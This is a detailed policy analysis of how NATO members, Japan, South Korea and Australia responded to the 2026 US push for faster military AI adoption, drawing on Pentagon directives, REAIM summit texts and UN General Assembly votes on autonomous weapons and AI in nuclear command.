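# How US allies have responded to Washington's push for speed in military AI

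## What Washington changed, and what its allies had agreed with it before

Military artificial intelligence ranges from software that sorts satellite images to drones that pick their own targets. Governments have argued for more than a decade about how much of the decision to use force they may hand to such systems. For most of that time, the United States and its allies mostly preferred national rules and voluntary principles to a treaty, and they agreed that people must answer for what the systems do. Since 2025 the US government has told its armed forces to adopt AI faster and has stopped backing several international texts on human control. NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia depend on American protection and plan to fight alongside American forces, so each has had to decide how much of its earlier position to keep.

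### The common ground of 2023

Much of that earlier position rested on an internal Pentagon rule. The Department of Defense issued *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The 2012 version, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, a research group, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This definition has spread well beyond Washington. Under it, a person acts at the start, as when a ship's crew switches on an anti-missile gun, which then finds, picks and fires at incoming missiles until the crew switches it off.

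The directive does not forbid such weapons. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office at the time of the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a phrase the Department of Defense repeated when it described the update. Senior officials must also review certain autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. The main difficulty is the word "appropriate". Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

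People, including some in the Pentagon, often think Directive 3000.09 is stricter than it is. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". But under the directive's definition, an autonomous weapon can fire with no operator in the loop at that moment, and the review procedure exists so that officials can approve some of these weapons. The boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is also less fixed than it looks. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points out that some weapons are classed as semi-autonomous, meaning an operator has to choose the target, only because of policy.

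The other American text of 2023, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, was open to other governments. The United States launched it that February in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The declaration has no legal force. Governments that endorse it undertake to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, test it, have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, and make it possible to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, including Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Australia.

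The declaration also uses American vocabulary. It does not contain the phrase "meaningful human control", which many states and campaigners use for human involvement that is real and informed. The allies had therefore already accepted a fairly permissive common text, and that text is the starting point for judging how far anyone has moved since.

### Speed as policy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the AI Acceleration Strategy, a memorandum whose stated aim is "becoming an 'AI-first' warfighting force across all components". Its rationale is that moving too slowly now carries more risk than fielding systems that are imperfectly aligned with their users' intentions. Under this adoption-first approach, safeguards have to fit around the pace of adoption. Hegseth also told the department to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models, which Liang reads as implying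 a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints.

One vendor, the American company Anthropic, refused to drop contract terms against the use of its Claude models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate it a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Pentagon signed a contract with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI instead.

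Trump gave the policy presidential authority on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) begins by saying that earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy that hampered the pace of AI adoption". It rescinds National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden signed in October 2024, and orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The dispute with Anthropic clearly shaped what follows. Agencies must ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify a system that US forces depend on. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Any waiver lasts at most a year.

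That protection covers only the US government. The memorandum gives an allied army running the same American software no similar assurance against either the vendor or Washington.

The memorandum mentions allies in only one clause, oddly in a passage about intelligence on foreign AI. The director of national intelligence must prioritise analysing foreign AI technologies, along with foreign "AI governance and policies that pose a threat" to American security or competitiveness. The secretary of state must then devise a strategy for engaging allies and sharing the findings. The memorandum does not provide for writing rules with them. It mentions "human oversight" once, in a sentence that accuses America's competitors of neglecting it, and never uses the words "human judgment". It also does not warn about escalation, the danger that AI or decisions at machine speed could start, widen or speed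 up a conflict.

The memorandum also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required a review every year after that. This alarmed some in Congress, partly because of its possible effect on relations with allies. In a letter to Hegseth of 12 June, Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, warned that the United States could lose access, basing or overflight rights abroad after accidents with hastily fielded systems, and that adversaries might provoke such accidents to bring this about. He asked what the Pentagon had done to study the risk in so short a time.

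The deadline was 3 September, but no revised directive was public by early December 2026, so the 2023 version remains the only one allied governments can cite publicly. An unpublished revision may exist. Either way, part of the new policy is secret, because the memorandum also calls for a classified annex.

While the rules were still pending, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command at the Marine Corps base at Quantico on 30 September, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would bring the services' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained the timetable, which sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for naming a nominee for commander and 1 October 2027 for initial operating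 capability. The command is still only planned, and creating it requires authority from Congress, although the officials in charge wrote that Hegseth can delegate his existing powers if legislation does not come.

### What Washington kept

Readers of the June memorandum disagree about how much of it is new. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, goes further in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissing the passages on constitutional rights as lip service.

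*What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, contains separate assessments by two former officials who know the older policies firsthand and see more continuity. Horowitz, who had explained the 2023 directive to reporters as an official, finds "more continuity than change" in the policy itself once the rhetoric is set aside. Commanders stay responsible for how their forces use AI, as they were under Biden. He also thinks updating Directive 3000.09 is sensible given how fast the technology moves, depending on what the update contains. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the chief responsible AI officer at the National Security Agency, reads the memorandum as an attempt to have both speed and safeguards.

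The memorandum gives them considerable support. It requires all AI that the agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. Testing and validation remain compulsory. Accountability must run through the chain of command, which is close to what the 58 endorsers of the Political Declaration had agreed.

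Horowitz doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out a responsible AI policy, and in October a congressional watchdog gave some grounds for that doubt. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), officials said that weapons and projects with AI capabilities do not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines.

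Nguyen's remark about testing probably matters more to the allies. Biden's framework sent advanced models to a civilian standards body for voluntary tests and pressed for shared international norms, while Trump's brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a contract term. On this reading, policy changed most in Washington's dealings with other countries. A government can keep commanders accountable at home and still lose interest in agreeing international texts. That fits the conduct of American diplomats, who declined to sign the outcome of the February 2026 summit in Spain and took a similar line in votes in New York and in drafting in Geneva.

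### Congress and "appropriate levels of human judgment"

The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to write the Pentagon's formula into law. Its draft of the annual defence policy act for 2027, finished on 10 June, would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Liang, systems would have to let operators supervise them, include a way to intervene or stop them, return safely to manual control if they fail, and record the data and logic behind target selection. The department would have to track failures and near misses in a central repository. The draft would also ban using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had also wanted to ban.

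NOTUS objects that the bill does not explain what the human judgment would look like. The objection seems right despite Liang's list, which describes equipment (a stop function, a log, a screen with adequate data). An operator could have all of it and still approve targets without time to think about them.

The draft does not reject the push for speed. The Republican majority accepted the text, which came largely from two senior Democrats, and the same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous and AI technologies. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary lists permission for a robotic and autonomous systems command among the bill's reforms. The House committee's version instructs the Pentagon to update its directive with many of the same issues in mind but leaves the substance to the department. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense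 Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to put robust guardrails into the final act.

If the Senate's language becomes law, a later defence secretary will find it harder to drop the American formula, and allies that use similar wording will be able to cite a statute. Until then, the formula depends on a directive that the president has ordered the Pentagon to rewrite.

### Weapons that select and software that proposes

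Almost all the official language so far concerns weapons that fire without further human action. But much of the AI that armies already use in war consists of decision-support systems, software that finds, ranks or proposes targets or actions, which people then approve. A subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee wants controls on this software too. Its list of uses, reported in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, describes the category fairly well: operational planning, target development, "weaponeering" (matching a weapon to a target) and recommending an engagement.

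Autonomous weapons and decision-support software act at different stages of the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. An autonomous weapon handles the last steps. Once someone activates it, the weapon itself selects a particular vehicle or radar and fires. Decision-support software works on the earlier steps. It might compare new images with old ones, mark a building as a probable headquarters, rank it 40th on a target list and suggest a weapon. If an officer approves the strike, an ordinary missile with little or no autonomy carries it out.

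Directive 3000.09 governs weapons, while software that proposes targets falls under the general rules for targeting. These include the joint targeting doctrine, the manual for how US forces choose, strike and assess targets. According to reports in June 2026, the Pentagon had also revised that manual. This division suits governments because one that promises never to field a weapon without human control can keep that promise to the letter while buying software that proposes thousands of targets.

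Some analysts think the division is no longer useful. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, argues that the AI-enabled kill chain should count as a weapon system in its own right, since the software increasingly determines what to strike and when. Witnesses at a hearing in Washington on 16 September raised a narrower concern, telling members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The concern is that an officer who has a few seconds per target and sees only what the software displays has little basis for rejecting a strike.

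### The Iran war and the school at Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran at the end of February 2026 turned this into a public controversy. The American part, Operation Epic Fury, relied on AI tools to sift large amounts of data and help identify likely targets. According to NOTUS, Claude reportedly helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours. If the figure is right, there was an attack about every minute and a half on average, but many teams would have worked in parallel, so the rate does not show how long anyone looked at a given target. A few weeks earlier, the US military had reportedly used Claude in the raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI*.

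In the first days of the war, an American strike hit a girls' school in the Iranian town of Minab. NOTUS reports as fact that the strike was a mistake and that the target data listed the school as a military facility. It is less certain about the cause, attributing the error to "reportedly outdated data". Critics of the Pentagon's targeting programme constantly cite Minab, but AI's involvement remains an allegation. A human analyst with an old database could have made the same error, and the use of AI across the campaign does not show that software proposed the school as a target.

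The strike matters for the allies either way. As far as anyone has shown, no autonomous weapon was involved, so a ban on autonomous weapons would not have protected the school. Someone could have followed every procedure and approved the target in good faith, but the approval would have been only as reliable as the data behind it. A government that wants meaningful human control in a war like this one has to specify what its officers must know, and how much time they must have, before they approve a target. Those requirements have to cover decision-support software as well as weapons.

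### Three questions for each ally

Official statements on military AI are easy to make and hard to compare. A government can repeat its old formula at a summit and sign a contract for targeting software in the same month. It can also fall silent on a subject without ever announcing a change. Three questions bring out most of what matters:

- Has the ally kept its wording on human control? The formulas differ in strength, from the American "appropriate levels of human judgment" to "meaningful human control", so a switch from one to another counts as a change even if both contain the word "human". It also matters whether the wording covers decision-support systems or only autonomous weapons.
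- Has it kept its warnings about escalation? These are easier to lose than promises about human control, because no commander's duties depend on them. They are also what adoption-first policy has the least room for: if the main danger is being slow, a warning about decisions at machine speed is a warning against the policy.
- What has it bought, fielded and voted for in the meantime? Contracts, deployments and recorded votes cost a government something, in money or in Washington's goodwill, and they are the best check on the wording.

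## The A Coruña summit of February 2026

The allies faced their first open test less than four weeks after Hegseth issued his acceleration memorandum. On 4 and 5 February 2026, delegations from 85 states met in A Coruña, Spain, for the third REAIM summit. Middle powers have led the series. The Netherlands hosted the first summit with South Korea as co-host, and South Korea hosted the second. Each summit ends with a nonbinding text that governments can choose to endorse. The United States endorsed the first two texts but not the third, so its allies had to decide whether to sign without it.

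### The texts Washington endorsed

The Hague summit of February 2023 produced the REAIM Call to Action (2023), a cautious document in which governments mostly acknowledged problems. They pledged to ensure that humans "remain responsible and accountable for decisions" when using AI, and they called for human oversight, "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities". They also noted worldwide concern about unintended escalation, but the text does not mention nuclear weapons. It is even-handed about the pace of adoption, warning that a military may be at a disadvantage if it adopts AI late and may cause inadvertent harm if it adopts AI before enough research and testing. The Pentagon's 2026 strategy puts nearly all the weight on the risk of adopting late.

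The Government of the Netherlands (2023) listed 57 endorsers of the *REAIM 2023 Call to Action* (2023), including the United States and China. The call to action announced a Global Commission to work out how to develop and use military AI responsibly.

The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed text, the REAIM Blueprint for Action (2024). In it, governments agreed to maintain appropriate human involvement, including measures on "human judgement and control over the use of force", and said that responsibility and accountability "can never be transferred to machines". They listed dangers including an arms race, miscalculation, escalation and a lower threshold for conflict.

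The Blueprint also contained a sentence on nuclear weapons, which the Hague text had lacked. It called for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The word "informing" extends the principle beyond the launch order to the warnings and analysis that leaders would rely on when deciding.

Two days after the 2024 summit closed, the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 supporting states in *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). They included the United States, Britain, Japan and Australia, according to *International Guidelines for Military AI*, while China and roughly 30 others did not join them. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, welcomed the greater detail. "Now we are getting more towards action", he told Reuters in a report carried by Swissinfo.

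### What happened to the Seoul wording

The organisers postponed the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). Spain prepared it with the Netherlands and South Korea. According to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the three countries co-hosted a consultation with officials from 12 Asia-Pacific countries, and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research helped to organise it. The resulting text, the REAIM Pathways to Action (2026), lists no drafters. It has 28 numbered paragraphs, and the "20 principles" mentioned in press reports are roughly the recommendations that start at paragraph 8.

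The wording on human control became softer. The new text drops the Seoul phrase about control over the use of force and does not use the term "human control". The closest replacement is a paragraph saying that decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement". The text calls for an "appropriate" degree of human involvement, taking into account the operational context, the function performed, the system's technical characteristics, the risks and benefits, and human factors such as training and fatigue.

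This is a loss for anyone who wanted a commitment about weapons, but the paragraph deals directly with software that proposes targets, which the Blueprint only listed among the applications that deserved attention. Governments that signed it will find it harder to claim that their promises cover only autonomous weapons. The paragraph still sets no minimum, so an officer with a few seconds per target could be exercising "appropriate" judgement if the commander considers the context urgent enough. The Hague text of 2023 came closer to addressing this problem by mentioning constraints in time, but later texts have not repeated the phrase.

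The wording on accountability remained and became more practical. It assigns legal and ethical responsibility to states and individuals, "rather than machines and algorithms", for what they do and fail to do. The recommendations include audit trails, incident reporting, clear chains of command and reviews after operations. Many carry qualifiers such as "consider", "encourage" or "where appropriate". Even so, a state that kept such records could much more easily establish why a strike like the one at Minab went wrong.

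The text also kept escalation, though in a narrower form. Its opening paragraph lists "miscalculation, bias, loss of control or escalation" among the risks. A later one recommends that states consider crisis-communication arrangements to reduce the danger of unintended escalation, which is more concrete than anything in the Blueprint. The references to an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict, which both concern what governments choose to do with AI, disappeared. The remaining language is mostly about accidents and misunderstandings. It is also easier to reconcile with a policy of rapid adoption, since a government can set up a hotline without slowing its purchases.

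The summit dropped the Seoul sentence on nuclear weapons. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from a research school in Singapore, finds this unsurprising because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. That reluctance would explain why the summit did not take up the Global Commission's recommendation for a legally binding agreement on human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but not why it dropped the weaker Seoul sentence, which two nuclear-armed states, the United States and Britain, had endorsed only 17 months earlier.

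The new text is, by its own description, a step towards putting the principles of the two earlier documents into practice. Those documents still stand, and the allies did not formally withdraw anything by signing the new one. But a diplomat who wants a REAIM text on nuclear decisions now has to cite the 2024 document.

### Who signed

On the day, 35 of the 85 attending states (41 per cent) signed the joint declaration, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). In Seoul, about two-thirds of the more than 90 states at the ministerial meeting had given their support within two days. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026) names Canada, Germany, France, Britain, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine among the first signers.

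More governments joined afterwards. RSIS counted 40 endorsements on 26 February, and the official list in the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45. The list is undated, so the total may have changed since. Japan and Australia are on it, but it does not show when each state signed, so either could have been among the original 35 or waited to see who else would join.

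All seven allied governments that this report examines individually (Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Australia) therefore signed without the United States. The Spanish list of signatories includes 24 of NATO's 31 members other than the United States.

The seven missing members are Poland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia, Montenegro and North Macedonia. All seven had endorsed the 2023 text. Albania, Hungary and Iceland signed in 2026 but are absent from the 2023 list.

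Turnover was larger outside NATO. Of the 57 names on the 2023 list, 24 are missing from the 2026 list: the United States, China, the seven NATO members and 15 others, among them Jordan, Kuwait, Qatar, Malaysia, Serbia and Rwanda. Twelve states appear only on the 2026 list, including Austria, Ireland, Kenya, Pakistan, the Philippines and Ukraine. The 2026 coalition is smaller, and more than a quarter of its members were not on the 2023 list.

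### Why fewer governments signed

Neither the Reuters report nor *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (2026), by Horowitz and Kahn, gives an official American reason for staying out. The text does not suggest an obvious one, since its language of "appropriate" involvement and human "judgement" is close to the Pentagon's own, and much of what it recommends on testing, training and chains of command resembles the Political Declaration. Horowitz and Kahn observed that the American and Chinese delegations were both substantially smaller than in Seoul, which suggests that neither government had much interest in the process.

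The commitments require little, which also limits what an ally's signature proves. A government that had endorsed the Political Declaration could accept nearly everything in the Pathways without changing its military plans. Signing did show that it was willing to appear on a list that did not include the United States. RSIS notes that the possible annexation of Greenland was straining relations between the United States and Europe at the time.

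Brekelmans attributed the general hesitation to a "prisoner's dilemma", telling Reuters that governments want responsible restrictions but do not want to limit themselves compared with adversaries. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other side does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. Applied to military AI, this means that an army gains from dropping its safeguards whether or not its rivals keep theirs.

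The comparison fits a binding limit on weapons better than it fits the A Coruña text. A competent army would want to test its systems properly and train the people who use them even if Russia did neither. Brekelmans seemed to half accept this, since he went on to argue that developing AI faster and working on its responsible use "go hand-in-hand". His dilemma also does not explain why America's absence should have made a difference, because the rivals he named were Russia and China.

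Other accounts do connect the low number of signatories to Washington. Several attendees and delegates told Reuters that transatlantic tension and uncertainty about where it would lead had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Horowitz and Kahn argue that states unsure how their relations with the great powers will develop find it hard to endorse principles those powers might oppose. Ariga (2026) makes much the same point from Tokyo in *Racing Ahead, Falling Apart*, adding that signers could later find themselves out of step with a great power they depend on.

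The seven NATO members missing from the lists fit this account reasonably well. Poland and the Baltic states border Russia and rely heavily on American protection, so a public disagreement with Washington could hurt them more than it would hurt Spain. But Finland and Norway also border Russia, and both signed. The lists also don't show whether a government refused to sign or was slow to decide.

Other explanations have little to do with the United States. Yasmin Afina, a researcher at the UN disarmament institute who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. If so, the progress "towards action" that Brekelmans had welcomed in 2024 drove some supporters away. RSIS thinks the process lost momentum because of the postponement. It rejects the suggestion that states had simply moved on to the UN General Assembly, since the Netherlands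 and South Korea sponsored the resolutions on military AI there as well. That doesn't rule out the suggestion, because the sponsors may regard the two forums as complementary while a small foreign ministry decides that one is enough.

China's earlier departure is a rough comparison. China endorsed the 2023 text but not the 2024 one, and the number of signers still rose from 57 to 61. A great power can evidently leave without others following, although few of the other signers depended on China for their defence. In 2026 the American departure coincided with the more detailed text, the delay and the quarrel over Greenland, so the number of signatures cannot show how much each mattered.

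Support for the summit's text was lower than at Seoul, and the ten later endorsements closed less than half of the gap. Support hardly fell among Washington's closest and best-armed allies. Most of the loss came from states outside the alliance, whose relations with the United States differ so much from one another that American influence is unlikely to explain all of it. The seven states in central and eastern Europe are the strongest case for such influence, but even there the evidence is circumstantial.

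It is uncertain whether the allies will get another chance to sign such a text. The Pathways call on "upcoming REAIM hosts" to continue the work, but RSIS reported three weeks after the summit that nobody had indicated whether there would be a summit in 2027. Horowitz and Kahn want the middle powers to carry on however much Washington and Beijing take part, and to take over some of the training and advice for other countries that the United States used to organise under the Political Declaration.

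## Votes at the UN General Assembly on autonomous weapons, military AI and nuclear command

UN votes are better evidence of allies' positions than the A Coruña list of signatories. Every delegation votes on the same text on the same day, and the record distinguishes votes against from abstentions.

Each autumn the First Committee, the General Assembly's committee on disarmament, votes on draft resolutions, and the full Assembly usually votes on them again in December. Three of these resolutions deal with military AI:

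- Austria leads one on autonomous weapons, which has come to a vote every year since 2023.
- The Netherlands and South Korea lead one on AI in the military domain more broadly, which dates from 2024.
- Mexico leads one on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, which first came to a vote in 2025.

The table shows the votes of 2025, when all three subjects were on the agenda. The United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) gives each country's committee vote on military AI and on nuclear command. The autonomous weapons column shows the Assembly's vote of 1 December and relies on Bruun and colleagues, who name every state that opposed the text or abstained. They name none of the seven allies, so the table counts all seven as voting in favour, although they would not have named an ally that missed the vote either.

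| Government | Autonomous weapons | AI in the military domain | AI in nuclear command |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against (for in 2024) | Against (for in 2024) | Against |
| United Kingdom | For | For | Against |
| France | For | For | Against |
| Germany | For | For | Abstained |
| Netherlands | For | For | Abstained |
| Japan | For | For | Abstained |
| South Korea | For | For | Abstained |
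| Australia | For | For | For |
| All states (for, against, abstaining) | 164, 6, 7 | 163, 5, 5 | 115, 8, 44 |

### Autonomous weapons

The United States voted for the autonomous weapons resolution in 2024 and against it in 2025, alongside Russia, Belarus, North Korea, Burundi and Israel. Bruun and colleagues think the change of administration is part of the explanation, together with geopolitical tension and national objections to the wording. The 2025 vote came more than five weeks before Hegseth issued the AI Acceleration Strategy, which formally made speed Pentagon policy. At the time, Directive 3000.09 still required "appropriate levels of human judgment".

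Israel, which had abstained in 2024, moved in the same direction as the United States, but none of the seven allies did. Among other NATO members, only Poland and Türkiye abstained, and they may not have been following Washington, since abstentions were more common in 2024, when the United States voted in favour. *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, reports 13 abstentions in the committee that year, and the coalition's *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports eight a year later.

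Overall support hardly changed. In the committee, 161 states voted in favour in 2024, 156 in 2025 and 163 in 2026. The dip in 2025 seems to reflect lower attendance, because eight fewer delegations voted that year and the share in favour was 91 or 92 per cent each year. In the full Assembly, support rose from 152 votes in 2023 to 166 in 2024 (Podar, 2024, *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*) and was 164 after the American reversal.

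The 2025 text warns broadly about escalation, listing an arms race, "miscalculations, lowering the threshold for and escalation of conflicts", and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. The summit text signed in A Coruña, Spain, three months later dropped the arms race and the lower threshold. The allies that signed it had recently accepted stronger language at the UN, so the softer summit text is weak evidence that they had changed their minds.

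The resolution's main request is more contentious than the resolution as a whole. In 2025 it called on the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the treaty under which states discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva, to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025*, a tally kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records a separate vote on that paragraph. Only 138 states voted in favour and 14 abstained, twice as many abstentions as on the whole resolution. A government could therefore vote for the resolution without wanting negotiations. Britain also delivered an explanation of vote on behalf of a group of states. Governments often use such statements to support a text while recording their own reading of it.

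The 2026 version was blunter and asked for more. On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the First Committee for draft resolution L.37, which calls on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons systems". Five voted against: the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. None of the seven allies did. Nine states abstained, but *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) does not name them. The most likely are those that abstained the previous December: Argentina, China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The list of opponents does not rule out an abstention by one of the seven allies, which would be a significant retreat.

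### AI in the military domain

Washington also reversed itself on the Dutch and South Korean resolution. The Assembly adopted the first version in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with only Russia and North Korea opposed. It adopted the second a year later by 167 votes to 5, with the United States, Israel and Burundi among those opposed.

The resolution on military AI is modest. Its 2024 version asked the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, to collect governments' views on military uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. These uses include decision-support software, which the Austrian resolution largely leaves out. Only 31 states replied, compared with 73 in a similar exercise on autonomous weapons the year before, and Bruun and colleagues infer that governments have less developed positions on the wider subject. Respondents saw many advantages, including greater speed and precision.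 They also raised concerns about the shrinking time for targeting decisions, the loss of human control over the use of force, and unintended escalation. Many considered these risks greatest where AI supports decisions to use force.

The 2025 version scheduled three days of informal exchanges in Geneva for June 2026, open to all states and to companies, academics and campaigners. It did not set up a negotiation or limit any system. Guterres had recommended that states take steps towards a dedicated process on military AI, and a government opposed to such a process might have seen the meeting as the start of one.

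The committee also voted separately on seven of the operative paragraphs, which contain a resolution's requests and decisions. All seven allies, including Britain and Japan, voted for every one of them. The United States voted against six, twice as the only state opposed, and voted for the other one.

The sponsors are not hostile to military AI. The Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80* statement to the committee argued that AI can protect civilians and prevent wars in the right hands, and can do the opposite in the wrong ones. Even an ally buying AI as fast as it could would easily have agreed with this. Votes on the resolution therefore indicate willingness to keep talking within the UN more than any particular view of human control.

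The allies have been more willing to lead on a broad text about responsible use than on one that points towards new rules for weapons. Co-sponsoring a resolution is a slightly stronger signal than voting for it, because a government has to put its name to the text beforehand. Britain, France, Germany and Australia were among the main co-sponsors of the Dutch and South Korean text on responsible use in 2025. Japan was not, although it voted in favour and may have added its name later. The main sponsors of the Austrian resolution on autonomous weapons included none of the seven allies and only one NATO member, Belgium.

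The seven NATO members missing from the list of signatories at A Coruña, including Poland and the Baltic states, had all voted for the Dutch and South Korean resolution three months earlier, despite American opposition. All but Montenegro were also among its main co-sponsors. Fear of displeasing Washington may explain their absence from the list, and it could have grown over the winter as the quarrel about Greenland did. But these governments had been willing to oppose Washington on the resolution, which makes slowness or doubts about the more detailed summit text somewhat more likely explanations.

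### AI in nuclear command

Mexico's resolution aims to keep nuclear weapon systems under human control and expresses concern that technical problems with AI could lead to accidental use, according to the Japan Broadcasting Corporation's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025). Mexico told the committee that the text would cost nothing and create no new mechanism or process, according to the automatic transcript in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

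Britain and France did join the United States in voting against this resolution on 31 October 2025, along with Russia, Israel, North Korea, Argentina and Burundi. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so none of the nine nuclear-armed states supported it. All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own abstained, as did Japan and South Korea, which also rely on American nuclear protection. Australia relies on it too but voted in favour. The full Assembly later adopted the text by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

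In a joint paper for the 2022 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the three Western opponents (the United States, Britain and France) had already promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Seoul Blueprint of 2024 repeated this commitment almost word for word. In June 2025 Guterres urged all nuclear-armed states to agree that humans, not machines, would make any decision on nuclear use.

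A government could vote against Mexico's resolution and still stand by the 2022 pledge. The pledge is a statement by three nuclear powers about their own conduct, in words they chose, while the resolution came from states without nuclear weapons. Mexico said when introducing it that the measures had to be understood in the expectation of complete nuclear disarmament, and that only the total elimination of nuclear weapons guarantees safety from them. Britain and France base their defence on keeping these weapons, so they would have found this difficult to endorse even if they agreed with all the resolution's provisions on AI.

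The United States, Britain and France seem to have a standing partnership on nuclear matters that extends to AI. Reaching Critical Will lists them together among the governments that explained their votes on Mexico's resolution, and does the same for several other nuclear resolutions that autumn. Britain and France also don't need an American lead. Both voted against a resolution on helping the victims of nuclear use and testing, while the United States abstained.

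The nuclear vote is poor evidence that Britain and France adopted Washington's new approach to AI, but it does show a limit to their willingness to warn about escalation. Neither opposed the Austrian resolution, which listed many dangers, yet both refused a similar warning about the systems that control their own nuclear arsenals.

Most of the other five allies abstained on Mexico's text, but their votes suggest some sympathy for it. Germany, the Netherlands and South Korea voted against a resolution from the same session that called for faster nuclear disarmament, and Australia abstained. When the subject was human control of AI in nuclear command, the first three abstained and Australia voted in favour, so all four showed less than their usual resistance to disarmament texts. Japan abstained on both resolutions.

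Allies also differed in the votes on single paragraphs. Japan, Canada and Belgium supported one of the operative paragraphs, although they abstained on the whole text. South Korea voted against a paragraph in the preamble, alongside the United States, Britain, France and Russia. It was the only non-nuclear ally among the seven to vote against any part of the text that the committee considered separately. Thirteen months earlier, it had hosted the summit that called for human control over nuclear decisions. South Korea borders North Korea and depends on the American deterrent, so it may well prefer to make such calls in a text that it has helped to write.

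Mexico's resolution was new in 2025, so there is no earlier vote to compare allies' positions against. The split follows which countries have nuclear weapons and which rely on an ally's for protection, with Australia as the main exception. That division is much older than current American AI policy.

### What a vote costs

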